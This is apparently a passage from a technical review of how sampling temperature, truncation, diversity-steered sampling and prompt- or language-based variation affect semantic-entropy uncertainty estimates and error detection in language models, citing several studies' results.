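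Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a much larger test on GSM8K, using base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models and 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried the same number of settings for each method and compared the best scores. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other methods. With a different prompt format, it did better on two of 12 models.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compare methods at the same temperature, while Schaeffer and colleagues compare the best score each method can reach when the user is free to choose the temperature. Comparing best scores is right for a user who wants good answers, but the best temperature for accuracy may well be low, so the comparison doesn't show which method produces better samples at T = 2.

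On that narrower point, they concede that the data weakly suggest a benefit from min-p at higher temperatures, but performance there is meaningfully worse than at standard temperatures. The lower performance matters less for samples that only measure uncertainty, since nobody reads them. La Rosa similarly found that between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, truncation improved accuracy mainly for models that the higher temperature had damaged. For models whose accuracy was stable, no truncation method in the test beat plain temperature sampling.

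Neither side measured uncertainty. Schaeffer and colleagues examined accuracy and ratings of quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues computed entropy on GSM8K, but only over the correct answers, to avoid counting errors as useful variety. That makes sense for finding several ways to solve a problem, but for error detection it leaves out the disagreement between right and wrong answers that would signal a possible error. Liu's tests of top-p can't supply the missing evidence because they included no temperature above 1.

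### Keeping the user's answer at a low temperature

Users see little of this if the system shows them an answer sampled at a low temperature, but garbled samples still add false clusters to the disagreement score.

Suppose the coherent samples all agree, and some of the ten samples are garbled. Counting samples gives the following semantic entropies.

| Garbled samples out of ten | Semantic entropy (nats) |
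|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.94 |

Two garbled samples have almost the same effect on entropy as a real 6–4 split between two answers, which gives 0.67 nats. If garbling is equally common in right and wrong answers, it adds noise to the scores and makes errors harder to detect. It can also create a false link between the scores and answer length, because longer answers are garbled more often whether or not they are right.

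Discarding the garbled samples solves part of the problem but takes more computation. In the first example, only 24% of 100-token answers contained no unsuitable tokens at T = 1.2, so getting ten clean samples would take about 42 attempts on average, compared with 11 for five-token answers. Filtering may also favor answers that take few words to state, since they are less likely to be garbled.

The temperature used for the answer shown to the user can also be too low. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that models answering questions about very long documents fell into endless loops more often at T = 0 than at T = 1. Of the ten models with a significant looping problem, eight looped less often with each increase in temperature, from 0 to 0.4, 0.7 and 1. With 200,000 tokens of context, Qwen3 Next 80B looped in 4.8% of cases at T = 0. With 32,000 tokens,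 most models had almost no loops at any temperature. A low temperature is therefore still safe for the visible answer to ordinary questions, but a system that reads long documents may need a moderate one.

### Steering samples away from each other

Temperature makes all unlikely tokens more probable, whatever they mean. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, instead penalise tokens that would repeat the meaning of an earlier sample. At each step they change the log-probability of a candidate token y_t to

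log q(y_t) = log p(y_t) − λ max_s E(y_≤t, s)

Here p is the model's own distribution, s runs over the samples already drawn, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. E is the average of the probability that the unfinished answer implies an earlier sample and the probability that the sample implies the answer. Both probabilities come from a small classifier that Park and Cho adapted to handle unfinished text.

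Steered samples would disagree even if the model were certain, so they must be reweighted before their disagreement can measure uncertainty. Each sample's weight is p/q, its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steered distribution. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.99 and another answer with probability 0.01, and steering makes the two equally common. The weights are 1.98 and 0.02, which restore the original proportions and give a semantic entropy of 0.056 nats. Ten ordinary samples would miss the second answer about 90% of the time and give an entropy of zero, while ten steered samples would almost always include it.

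Park and Cho compared steering against sampling at T = 1 and T = 2, using 16 samples per question. The next table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B Instruct. CoQA consists of questions about short passages.

| Questions | T = 1 | T = 2 | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

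Doubling the temperature helped on CoQA, hurt on TriviaQA and AmbigQA, and made no difference on the fourth question set. The standard deviations are mostly 0.03 to 0.08, so the gain could be noise, but the losses are larger. Across the models and question sets, steering beat T = 2 in 13 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one.

For two base models from the OPT family, T = 2 instead improved AUROC in five of seven comparisons and lowered it in one. If alignment had mainly sharpened the distribution, one would expect the aligned model to benefit more from the higher temperature. The models differ in age and design, though, so this is weak evidence against sharpening.

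The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because Park and Cho applied the same reweighting to every method. Reweighting gives a garbled sample at T = 2 very little weight, but it can leave the estimate depending on a handful of samples. Weighting the samples equally might have given better or worse results.

Steering also has drawbacks. The samples have to be generated one after another, so the time grows with their number, and the classifier has to score candidate tokens at every step. Steering also requires control over the model's token distribution, so it can't be used with services that only return text.

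### Variation from prompts and languages

Other methods change what the model responds to and leave the temperature at an ordinary level. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had models reason in different languages and then answer in English. They set the language by beginning the model's reasoning with a short phrase translated into that language. For each open-ended question, they drew one answer for each of 15 languages at T = 0.6 and compared these with 15 answers reasoned in English.

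For Qwen3-8B, the share of distinct answers rose from 28.6% with English to 43.7% with a mixture of languages. The mixture at T = 1 was about as diverse as English at T = 2, but without the flatter token distribution that leads to incoherent text at higher temperatures.

Using languages other than English appears to reduce quality only slightly. When all 15 answers used one such language, a judge model scored them on average 1.0 to 2.2 points lower out of 100 than when they used English. Xu and Zhang measured this at T = 0.6 and don't compare the quality of the language mixture at T = 1 with that of English at T = 2, so the mixture's advantage at equal diversity is likely but not established.

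The experiments also included questions about cultural values from the World Values Survey. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 changed the entropy of the answers by between −1.0 and +7.8 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Mixing languages added between 10.3 and 21.0 points. Neither these questions nor the open-ended ones have right answers, so the experiments don't show whether this disagreement would indicate errors. Some of it could reflect differences between cultures. On factual questions, an answer that changes with the language of reasoning might be a useful warning of error, but testing this would require questions with known answers.

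Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their account of typicality bias, uses an ordinary prompt to get several answers from the model in one reply, with a probability for each. It doesn't need a high temperature, so the alternatives should be as readable as any other output. However, a model asked for five answers will tend to supply five even when it is sure of one. The number of different answers therefore doesn't indicate uncertainty, and an error detector would have to rely on the stated probabilities. It would need the same AUROC test as a detector that uses high-temperature samples, with the same visible answer graded in both cases.

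A model can also use a higher temperature for only part of its output. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), the model first writes a brief statement of what it intends to say and then writes the full text from it. Using a higher temperature for the statement than for the text gave more coherent comments on news stories at the same level of diversity. The chance of sampling a bad token compounds with length, so it stays lower in a short statement, which can still change the content of everything after it. The experiment tested open-ended comments, and it's unclear whether varying the intention would produce different factual answers.

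### Limits on the temperature setting

Anyone who runs an openly released model can choose any temperature and truncation rule that the software supports, but users of commercial services are limited to the settings the provider allows. According to *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 accepted temperatures from 0 to 2, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 0 to 1.

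These models date from 2025, and the commercial models of late 2026 may allow different ranges. A provider can narrow the range or remove the setting in a new release, so a system that relies on samples drawn at high temperature may stop working when its model changes. Prompt-based methods avoid this problem because they don't depend on the setting.
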